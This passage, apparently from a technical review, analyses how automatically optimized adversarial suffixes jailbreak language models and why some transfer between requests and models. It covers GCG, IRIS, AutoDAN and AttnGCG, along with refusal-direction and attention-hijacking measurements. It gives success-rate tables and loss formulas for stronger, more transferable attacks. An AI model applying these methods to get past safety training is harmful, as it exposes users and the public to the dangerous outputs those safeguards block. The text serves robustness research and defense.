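The table gives the percentage of the 388 requests on which each attack succeeded on commercial models.

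| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
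| Any of these four strings succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Only the fourth row reports a single short suffix without any selection among several. It broke GPT-3.5 on just under half of the requests and GPT-4 on 29.1%, when 8.0% of requests to GPT-4 succeeded with no attack at all. The last row, which supplied the figures that people usually quote, allows four attempts per request. An attacker who can send four messages really does have that success rate, so the number is legitimate, but it describes a set of strings. (The paper's own text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than its results table.)

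The success criterion for the PaLM 2 column is even more lenient. The researchers sampled eight replies to every message and recorded a success if any of them was harmful. Under this rule, a rate of 36.1% could mean an average success rate per reply of anywhere from 4.5%, if each successful request yielded one harmful reply in eight, to 36.1%, if all eight were harmful. In the last row, the attack had up to 32 chances per request to succeed against PaLM 2.

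Joining the three suffixes into one string raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the message and asked for clarification. Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have helped greatly against Claude Instant and hurt slightly against GPT-4. However, only one suffix came from a search that included Guanaco, and in the replication on Llama, suffixes from identical settings differed considerably.

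In the four-model run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the loss on the source models kept slowly decreasing. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have overfit to the source models. They chose the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so they probably missed the one that transferred best.

They gave only a tentative explanation for why GPT-3.5 was so easy to attack. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which makes it something like a small copy of GPT-3.5, and earlier work on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. They proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. The paper includes a partial test, in which suffixes optimized on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer to a group of commercial models.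 That average doesn't show whether the extra successes came from Claude.

A content filter may also have contributed to the low figures for Claude. Claude's chat website apparently used one to block some messages before the model answered, although the API did not. The wording of the request also affected whether an attack succeeded. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all then succeeded. Changes as small as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions were often enough.

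### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes transfer reliably to models with serious safety training. They used open models because a company may patch a commercial model against known suffixes, or filter its inputs, without telling anyone. Six of their 13 models had learned to refuse through training on human or automated preferences: two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and two versions of Starling. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT and OpenChat.

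They used the same source models as the 2023 work and optimized three suffixes for each of three groups: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. The requests came from a 50-item subset of AdvBench that other researchers had chosen for variety, and 25 of them were used to optimize the suffixes. They then tested the suffixes on new models with the same 25 requests, so that only the model changed. They scored the replies with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, and reported the change in attack success rate that the suffix caused.

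Some suffixes worked on MPT and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Starling model, the average gain was zero. Since Meade and colleagues counted negative changes as zero before averaging, this implies that no suffix raised the rate on those models. OpenChat was also resistant, although it was not preference-trained.

Suffixes optimized on preference-trained models instead did not transfer consistently. The researchers tried each of the six models alone and each family's pair together, again with three suffixes per source. None of these suffixes worked on a Llama 2 model unless the search had used that family. Suffixes did not transfer even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, two sizes of the same model.

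Much of that last result reflects a failed search, so it is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. The three suffixes made for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's ASR by an average of 4 points. This is three successes in 75 attempts (25 requests per suffix), all from the same suffix. We can learn little about transfer from a suffix that fails on its source model. The suffixes made on the 7B model also had low and very variable gains on that model. Meade and colleagues stopped every search after 24 hours and acknowledge that some had not converged, although they argue that an average attacker would have less computing power than they used.

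They also compared ways of training a model to refuse. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that it imitated the chat model's refusals without its preference training. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to an average of only 0.2% of requests across five safety benchmarks. Yet GCG found effective suffixes for it within the first few steps, while the original chat model was slow and difficult to break. Both models started from the same base, but their training differed in more than the use of preferences, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of Meta's training made the difference. The result does show that a low rate of harmful replies to ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model will resist a search for adversarial suffixes.

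*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* has a narrower conclusion than its title. Meade and colleagues write that "we do not claim non-existence of triggers that transfer to APO models", where APO is their abbreviation for preference-trained. They claim that GCG doesn't find such suffixes reliably (in most runs) and that suffixes from one source don't transfer consistently (to most other models). They later retitled the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* and revised the abstract to say that triggers don't transfer consistently rather than that they aren't universal, which fits their experiments better.

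### Choosing the best of fifty suffixes

A claim about most runs can be true even if a few suffixes are exceptions, and an attacker needs only one. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for these exceptions in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues behind the best-of-392 comparison.) They ran GCG separately on 50 AdvBench requests to produce 50 suffixes, each made for one request on one model. They then tested every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models, using a newer version of Llama Guard as the judge.

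Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if the suffix made for request $j$ succeeds on request $i$, and 0 otherwise. The results for one target model then fill a table with $N = 50$ rows and 50 columns, and there are several ways to turn it into a single number:

$$\text{own request} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J_{ii}, \qquad \text{average suffix} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij},$$

$$\text{best suffix} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J_{ij}, \qquad \text{any suffix} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_j J_{ij}.$$

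The average, best-suffix and any-suffix rates can differ widely. Suppose that, of ten suffixes tested on ten requests, one works on every request and the rest never work. The average success rate is 10%, and the best suffix's rate is 100%. If each suffix instead works only on its own request, the average and best-suffix rates are both 10%. The any-suffix rate is 100% in both cases, because it corresponds to the weaker of the two statements in the previous section, that every case has some suffix that works. The best-suffix rate measures how widely a single suffix works across requests.

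The results looked more like the first case. On Llama-2, GCG suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were optimized for, but the best suffix succeeded on 88% of all requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. When suffixes were tested on a new model, choosing the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 94% on Vicuna, from 54% to 92% on one version of Mistral, and from 22% to 82% on another. Transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 also improved but remained fairly low. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes work this broadly.

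The score of the best of 50 candidates is inflated when the same requests are used to choose and score it. The inequality used earlier for the best of ten suffixes gives a margin of 28 points for the best of 50 on 50 requests. After subtracting that margin, the 88% on Llama-2 would still be at least 60%. Much of the 18% on Llama-3 could be luck, although the inequality is crude for rates that low.

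Even the average suffix did better on requests in general than suffixes did on their own requests. The 2023 results for Llama-2 showed the same oddity, which Huang and colleagues examined more closely. They repeated searches with ten random seeds and found large differences between runs, so part of the best suffix's advantage comes from picking a lucky run. Across the ten seeds, the five best source requests also gave significantly stronger suffixes than the five worst. Finally, they suggest that the usual target, an opening that agrees to one particular request, is a poor objective that traps the search in bad solutions.

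### Adding refusal to the search objective

Huang and colleagues suspected that the strongest suffixes work by switching off refusal in general, and designed a loss to do this deliberately. Their method, IRIS, uses the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations along which refused and answered prompts differ. To estimate it, they subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts. If $\hat r$ is that direction and $z$ ranges over the activations at the last input token throughout the model's layers, the loss for a prompt $p$ and suffix $s$ is

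$$-(1-\beta)\log P_M(y \mid p,s) + \beta\sum_z (\hat r^{\top} z)^2.$$

The first term is the usual one that rewards a chosen reply $y$. The second is small when the activations have little component along the refusal direction. The weight $\beta$ balances the two, and 0.75 worked best in a small set of trials. For $y$, IRIS replaces the stock "Sure, here is" opening with the answer the source model gives after the attacker removes the refusal direction from its activations.

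On Llama-3, the search succeeded on 58% of its own requests, compared with 2% for ordinary GCG. When tested on other models, each with its original request, these suffixes worked on 82% of requests in Vicuna and 90% in both versions of Mistral. The rates for ordinary GCG were 12% in Vicuna and 44% and 8% in the two versions of Mistral. On Llama-2 the gain was much smaller, from 0% to 8%, so even this method did not make transfer reliable between two generations of Meta's models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties of models' internals that correlate with transfer.

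For commercial models, Huang and colleagues picked the suffix that did best on the 50 original requests and tested it on 50 new ones, so they didn't choose and score it on the same requests. All the suffixes came from Llama-3. The researchers also added IRIS to AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that rewrites readable text, starting from a human-written jailbreak prompt. The table shows the percentage of new requests on which a single string succeeded.

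| Target model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 22 | 60 | 86 |
| Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers | not given | 74 | 34 | 46 |
| Mistral with Circuit Breakers | not given | 90 | 70 | 56 |

The well-known 76% success rate on GPT-4o comes from AutoDAN with IRIS. AutoDAN alone reached 56%, so much of that success comes from a handwritten starting text. A suffix that a program finds from scratch succeeds 22% of the time on GPT-4o, which is still a big improvement on 2%, and the gain on GPT-3.5 is larger. However, adding IRIS to AutoDAN lowered the rate from 70% to 56% on a Mistral model defended with Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt the internal activity leading to harmful output. With only 50 test requests, each figure has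 a margin of error of about 19 points.

The abstract's figures for newer models also come from the AutoDAN version. The next table compares the success rate of the best single string with the rate at which at least one of the 50 strings succeeds, on AdvBench and on HarmBench, a separate benchmark with 200 requests. A dash means the paper's main results include no figure.

| Target model | AdvBench, one string | AdvBench, any of 50 | HarmBench, one string | HarmBench, any of 50 |
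|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90 | 96 | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | – | 26 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 86 | 56 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86 | 90 | 73 | 85 |
| o1-mini | 54 | 88 | 43 | 71 |
| o1-preview | 48 | 82 | – | – |
| o3-mini | 66 | 78 | – | – |
| DeepSeek chat | 80 | 98 | – | – |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 90 | 100 | – | – |

The single-string rates are lower on HarmBench in every case where both figures exist. This could be because the strings came from AdvBench requests, because HarmBench requests are harder, or because HarmBench has its own judge. On o1-mini, a guardrail also rejected some messages before they reached the model. The true rates may be higher, because Huang and colleagues found that automated judges missed harmful replies to IRIS attacks two to three times as often as with other attacks, often because the reply was in a foreign language or in code.

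Trying 50 suffixes helps most when each suffix is weak but different suffixes succeed on different requests. On GPT-3.5, the best single suffix from ordinary GCG succeeded on 20% of requests, while for 70% of requests at least one of the 50 suffixes succeeded. On GPT-4o both figures were 2%, so trying more suffixes of the same kind did not help.

### How the results fit together

The 2024 and 2025 experiments mostly agree on the models they share. In both, Vicuna was easy to attack with transferred suffixes and Llama 2 was hard. Only Meade and colleagues tested Gemma and Starling, where the 2024 transfers failed completely, and only Huang and colleagues tested Mistral, where the 2025 transfers did best. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5 with the phrase-matching judge, and found little transfer to GPT-4.

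How the source and target models were trained explains some of the pattern. Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, and suffixes from Vicuna had an advantage against GPT-3.5 but not against Gemma or Llama 2. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3 suffixes made with IRIS also broke GPT-3.5. But the link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 makes the highest 2023 figure a poor guide to how a suffix will perform on an unrelated model.

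Preference training also seems to help target models resist adversarial suffixes, but some of its apparent benefit in Meade and colleagues' 2024 comparison may come from the system prompts. They gave Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat a long prompt that forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content, and gave Vicuna and Guanaco a short one that asks for helpful and polite answers. OpenChat, which surprisingly resisted without preference training, therefore had the strict prompt. The prompt cannot explain all the results, because Gemma resisted without a system prompt, and the copies of Llama 2 that the researchers fine-tuned with the strict prompt were easy to break.

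The 2024 transfer tests changed the judge, the set of requests and the target models together, so nobody can tell how much of the difference from 2023 each change caused. Phrase matching tends to give higher success rates than a judge that reads the reply, as the tests on small Qwen and Llama models showed, so it could have inflated some of the 2023 figures. But it can't have created the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 in the replication, because both models were scored by phrase matching.

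Selection probably accounts for most of the remaining disagreement. Suppose that one suffix in ten transfers well, which is at the top of the range that Huang and colleagues estimate. The chance that none transfers well is 73% for a researcher who makes three suffixes ($0.9^3$) and still 39% for one who makes nine. Averages over three suffixes, as in the 2024 work, measure what an attacker gets from a typical search, while the best of 50 measures what an attacker gets after 50 searches and a round of testing. Both results can be right about the same model. The one-in-ten estimate comes from other models and from suffixes made on single requests, so it can't be applied exactly, but it shows why a few failures don't rule out a strong suffix.

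### Searching again from an old suffix

As with a new conversation history, testing whether a new model is safe requires a new search instead of reusing old suffixes, and a weak search can still make the model seem safer than it is. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on only 2.5% of requests when it attacked the Circuit Breaker version of Llama-3 directly. Without any optimization on the defended model, one IRIS suffix from the undefended Llama-3 succeeded on 25% of requests, and at least one of 50 such suffixes succeeded on 65%. GCG's low success rate was therefore due as much to the weakness of GCG as to the strength of the defense.

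A new search can start from an existing suffix instead of placeholder tokens. GCG already keeps its current suffix when it adds a request, and Zou and colleagues found that adding requests gradually works better than starting with all of them. An attacker who changes models can likewise start the new search from a suffix that worked on the old model.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) developed this into a method with two search stages in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*. The first stage looks for a suffix that makes the model begin with an agreeable first token, whatever the request. The second starts from that suffix and optimizes the full target opening for the requests the attacker cares about. This also addresses the risk that a suffix aimed only at "Sure" will cancel the request. The starting suffix can come from another model or another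 set of requests. On HarmBench, a version that alternates between the two stages roughly doubled the success rate of the baseline search on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

This kind of reuse differs from cross-model transfer, in which the string stays the same. The attacker needs the new model's gradients, and the successful suffix may share few tokens with the old one. An old suffix that fails completely when pasted into a new model can therefore still shorten the search for one that succeeds.

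## Measurements inside models of why some suffixes transfer

Since 2024, researchers have measured the values a model computes while processing GCG suffixes to try to explain why a few transfer widely and most do not. These measurements can identify properties that correlate with transfer. Testing whether a property causes transfer requires changing it and checking whether transfer changes too, and those experiments have had more mixed results.

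### Computing a refusal direction

The models discussed here are transformers, which represent each input token as a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, and update it at each layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded activations in 13 open chat models for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They measured these at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started writing.

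For each layer and each of these token positions, they computed the same difference of averages that Huang and colleagues use in IRIS:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{harmful}} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{harmless}} a(p).$$

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. They chose among these by testing how well each one stopped refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, and how little it changed the model's other behavior.

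Removing the direction $v$ means subtracting from every activation $x$ its component along the unit vector $\hat v = v/\|v\|$, which leaves $x - \hat v(\hat v^{\top}x)$. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the direction was removed, but afterward they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding $v$ to the activations for harmless requests led the models to refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

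These tests justify the name "refusal direction". The subtraction compares harmful with harmless requests, so by itself it may only find a direction that marks dangerous topics. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a direction can separate two kinds of prompt without the model using it to decide whether to refuse.

Later work shows that a single refusal direction is a simplification that suits some models better than others. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of models that can call software tools, reports that removing the direction reduced refusals in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, although refusals on safety grounds resemble one another. According to a summary in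 *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it answers.

### Three measurements of a prompt and a suffix

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, use this direction to describe what a suffix does. Let $a(p)$ be the activation at the end of prompt $p$ and $a(p,s)$ the activation when suffix $s$ follows the prompt, both at the layer that supplied $v$. The refusal connectivity of a prompt measures how strongly it activates the direction before anyone adds a suffix:

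$$c(p) = \langle a(p), v\rangle.$$

The suffix push is the amount by which the suffix lowers that value:

$$\Delta(p,s) = \langle a(p), v\rangle - \langle a(p,s), v\rangle.$$

The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the direction. With $\pi(a) = \frac{\langle a,v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\,v$ for the part of an activation that lies along $v$,

$$\delta(p,s) = \big\|\,[a(p,s)-\pi(a(p,s))] - [a(p)-\pi(a(p))]\,\big\|_2 .$$

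A two-dimensional example shows how these measurements differ. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of $(4,3)$ and harmless ones $(1,-1)$, so that $v = (3,4)$, with length 5. A request at $(4,3)$ has a connectivity of $3\times4 + 4\times3 = 24$. If a suffix moves it to $(2,2)$, the connectivity falls to 14, a push of 10. The movement is $(-2,-1)$. Its component along the refusal direction is $(-1.2,-1.6)$, and its component at right angles is $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, which has length 1, so the orthogonal shift is 1. Another suffix might move the request more than twice as far, to $(8,0)$. The connectivity would still be 24, so the push would be zero and the orthogonal shift would be 5.

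If this invented model refused every request with a connectivity above 16, the suffix with a push of 10 would work here and the other would fail. But a push of 10 would not be enough for a request whose connectivity starts at 30.

### What goes along with transfer

Ball and colleagues measured these quantities on four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they ran GCG with 100 different random seeds on each of the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A large Llama model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

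They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a suffix works on a request. It accounts for some requests being easier to break than others, and for suffixes from the same source request resembling one another. The table shows the coefficients when the regression includes all three quantities. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when its quantity rises by one standard deviation.

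| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push has a clear positive effect in all five columns. On Llama 2, one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success by about 37, which raises the fitted probability for a typical request and suffix from about 0.06% to about 2%. On Vicuna, the request matters more than the suffix, and suffixes are much less likely to work on requests that strongly activate the refusal direction. The three quantities and their interactions account for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, the newest Llama in the table.

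The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it is associated with success on every model, with a coefficient of 2.54 on Llama 2. Adding push to the regression lowers that coefficient to −0.28. This is probably because suffixes that push hard also tend to cause a larger orthogonal shift, so the shift's coefficient reflected the effect of push.

A suffix is only slightly more likely to transfer when the new request is similar in meaning to the one it was made for. This similarity accounts for less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model, whether Ball and colleagues measured it from the model's own activations or with a separate program that compares sentences. For example, a suffix made for a request about fraud works only slightly better on other requests about fraud than on requests about other topics.

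The evidence on transfer between models comes from one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen fairly often, and their regression coefficients followed much the same pattern as those for Qwen's own suffixes. Suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 so rarely that no effects in the regression were significant. The results therefore support push much more strongly as an explanation of transfer between requests than of transfer between models.

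Push is also likely to correlate with success whatever the underlying mechanism, because Ball and colleagues measure it just before the reply begins, for the same request and suffix whose outcome they want to predict. If the activation at that point already reflects whether the model will refuse or comply, anything that makes the model comply will increase the measured push.

### Changing the prompt or the search

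Two experiments tried to change the quantities directly. In the first, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each request and found that versions with higher refusal connectivity were only slightly harder to break. The correlation was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which corresponds to about 1% and 3% of the variation. The instructions also allowed Vicuna to put a request in a hypothetical scenario. That framing may make a model more willing to answer for reasons unrelated to the refusal direction, so even this small effect may not come from connectivity.

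The other experiment added a reward for either push or orthogonal shift to the GCG loss on Llama 3.2, using 20 requests. With the best of six weights for push, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 pairs, but some other weights lowered it to about 1%. With the best weight for orthogonal shift, it rose from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 pairs (from 29 successes to 53). At the highest weight, only two attacks succeeded. Picking the best of six weights makes the altered losses look better, and pairs that share a suffix are not independent.

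These gains are small compared with the large coefficients in the regression. IRIS gained far more on a larger Llama model, but it also replaced the target reply. Both results suggest that pushing away from refusal can help a search, but they don't show how much of the ordinary difference between suffixes this push explains.

### Where the suffix acts

Push measures an effect of processing the suffix. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked for the step that produces this effect. In a transformer, information passes from one token to another only through attention. At each layer, a token's activation receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens before it, and the attention weights determine how much each of those tokens contributes.

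The study generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimized for one AdvBench request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The study calls this percentage the suffix's universality. It did not test whether the suffixes also work on other models.

To find where the suffix has its effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from various later tokens to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the template tokens just before the reply. Blocking it from the reply's tokens stopped attacks only occasionally. The blocked attacks still failed when they forced the reply to begin with "Sure", which suggests that the suffix does more than supply that word through the template tokens. Even when the reply began with a full agreeing opening, blocking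 stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They also ran the experiment in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. In each pair, they copied the vectors that attention had delivered to the template tokens in the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The copied vectors also contain information from the request and the rest of the input, so this result is weaker evidence about the suffix itself than the blocking test.

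### Scoring dominance

For a given layer, let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes through attention to the last template token, and let $Y$ be the sum of all these contributions. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T} y_i,\; Y\right\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes $(3,1)$ and the request contributes $(1,-1)$, the total is $Y = (4,0)$, and the suffix has a dominance of 0.75 and the request 0.25. Ben-Tov and colleagues call an unusually dominant suffix a hijacker. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In successful attacks, the request's contribution almost disappeared in the upper layers.

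This fits the results on the refusal direction. If the last template tokens receive little information from the harmful request, their activations should look less like the ones a harmful request usually produces, and this difference would be measured as push. Arditi and colleagues similarly describe adversarial suffixes as suppressing the spread of the refusal direction across token positions.

Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. There was no such relationship at the first and last layers. The trend held when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only attacks that had ended in a refusal, so dominance can't just reflect an imminent success, a concern that also applies to push. Still, with a correlation of 0.55,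 many suffixes have high dominance but modest universality.

### Strengthening and suppressing the effect

If dominance contributes to universality, a search that rewards dominance should find more universal suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by adding a reward to the GCG loss based on the attention weights from the template tokens to the suffix. As before, they ran each search on a single request. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

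Running ten of these searches takes about as much computing power as running one search on all ten requests together. In eight of nine comparisons, at least one of the ten suffixes beat the suffix from the joint search, though this compares the best of ten attempts with a single attempt. Only 6% of the individual suffixes beat the joint one on Gemma2, compared with 63% on Llama, so an attacker on Gemma2 would need to test the candidates to benefit.

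For the opposite test, the researchers ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They did this for every input, without identifying which tokens belonged to a suffix. On a set of attacks chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

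Together with the blocking experiment, this is good evidence that many GCG suffixes depend on attention from the template tokens. The suppression may not work as a lasting defense, because an attacker could search for new suffixes with it switched on.

### AttnGCG

An earlier method, *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), optimized attention directly. The researchers noticed that attention on the suffix and the success rate rose together during a GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two quantities that both rise over 500 steps will correlate even if neither affects the other, so this observation needed a test. The researchers averaged the last layer's attention weights from the reply tokens to the suffix tokens and added this average to the GCG loss as a reward.

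The table compares the average success rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Test | GCG | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each request, seven open models | 64.3% | 70.6% |
| One suffix on 100 new requests, the same seven models | 80.3% | 91.7% |
| Suffixes from two open models, used on older commercial models | 42.7% | 45.5% |

The reward helped most with new requests to the same model, raising the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 55% to 79%. The gain on commercial models was much smaller, and the average for these models includes one version of GPT-3.5 on which both methods succeeded at least 94% of the time. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then a recent model, GCG succeeded on 0.5% of requests and AttnGCG on 1%. Attention optimized on one model is evidently a poor predictor of where another model's attention will go.

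More attention on the suffix isn't always better for the attacker. Prompts from the genetic algorithm AutoDAN drew more attention away from the request than AttnGCG's did, but succeeded less often on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues explain that a model with too little attention on the request may agree to it and then write about something else.

A higher success rate also does not prove that attention was the cause. Huang and colleagues had suggested that the usual target opening traps GCG in poor solutions, and any useful extra loss term might help it escape. AttnGCG targets attention at the reply in the last layer, while the method of Ben-Tov and colleagues targets attention at the template tokens in most layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues found their method more effective for universality, as their blocking experiment suggested it would be.

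### Do similar models share weaknesses?

A suffix that dominates attention on one model could still fail on another that processes the same tokens differently. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether similar internal representations predict which models share weaknesses. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

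Activations from different models can't be subtracted from one another, since they may have different lengths and their coordinates have no common meaning. Angell and colleagues therefore compared neighborhoods. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for every prompt, the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the sets of neighbor pairs in two models. Their similarity is

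$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|},$$

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbor and 0 if they agree on none.

Angell and colleagues built attacks by applying 33 fixed jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. For every pair of models, they measured how well an attack's average score on one model predicted whether it would draw at least one reply that counted as harmful from the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models but varied widely for dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

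However, transfer can be highly predictable without being frequent. If the same five attacks out of a thousand work on two models, the prediction can be almost perfect even though nearly all the attacks fail on both. The most similar models may also come from the same company and have the same safety training, which could give them the same weaknesses even if their representations of harmless prompts play no role.

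Angell and colleagues tested whether greater similarity between models increases transfer by making models more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a source model on a target model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the source model's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on Gemma-2-27B's replies, for instance, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, the jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target. GCG suffixes optimized on the trained copy also transferred better than those optimized on the original.

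This is close to the test with imitation models that Zou and colleagues proposed, and it shows that imitating a target's harmless replies can improve transfer. It is less certain that similar representations are the reason, because the training also changes the source model's style and likely replies, and transfer did not increase exactly as measured similarity did.

A theoretical argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that text attacks may transfer even between models whose internal representations don't match. The argument starts with a model that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$ instead, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any text attack transfers perfectly.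 But an attack $\delta$ added directly to the representation changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$ in the first model and by $w\cdot Q\delta$ in the second. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best such attack on the first model has on average about 1% of its effect on the second, and half the time it moves the output in the wrong direction.

Their experiments mostly fit this explanation. Soft prompts, which are optimized vectors placed before the input in place of real tokens, worked on the models they were made for but rarely on others. They did transfer among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, and these versions had nearly parallel activations. The activations of independently trained models were barely aligned, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Another common measure, which compares the overall structure of the representations, reached 0.99 even for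 some independently trained pairs, so a high score on it doesn't guarantee that soft prompts will transfer.

GCG suffixes are text, so by this argument they can transfer between models with different coordinates if the models respond to text in similar ways. Neighbor overlap is the more relevant measure for them because rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change the overlap. When Gupta and colleagues optimized suffixes on two vision-language models and tried them, without images, on 14 others, success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model.

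### Predictions for a long history

All the suffix experiments in this section placed the attack in a single user message with no earlier turns. None of them measured a suffix's push or dominance deep in a conversation, so what follows are predictions.

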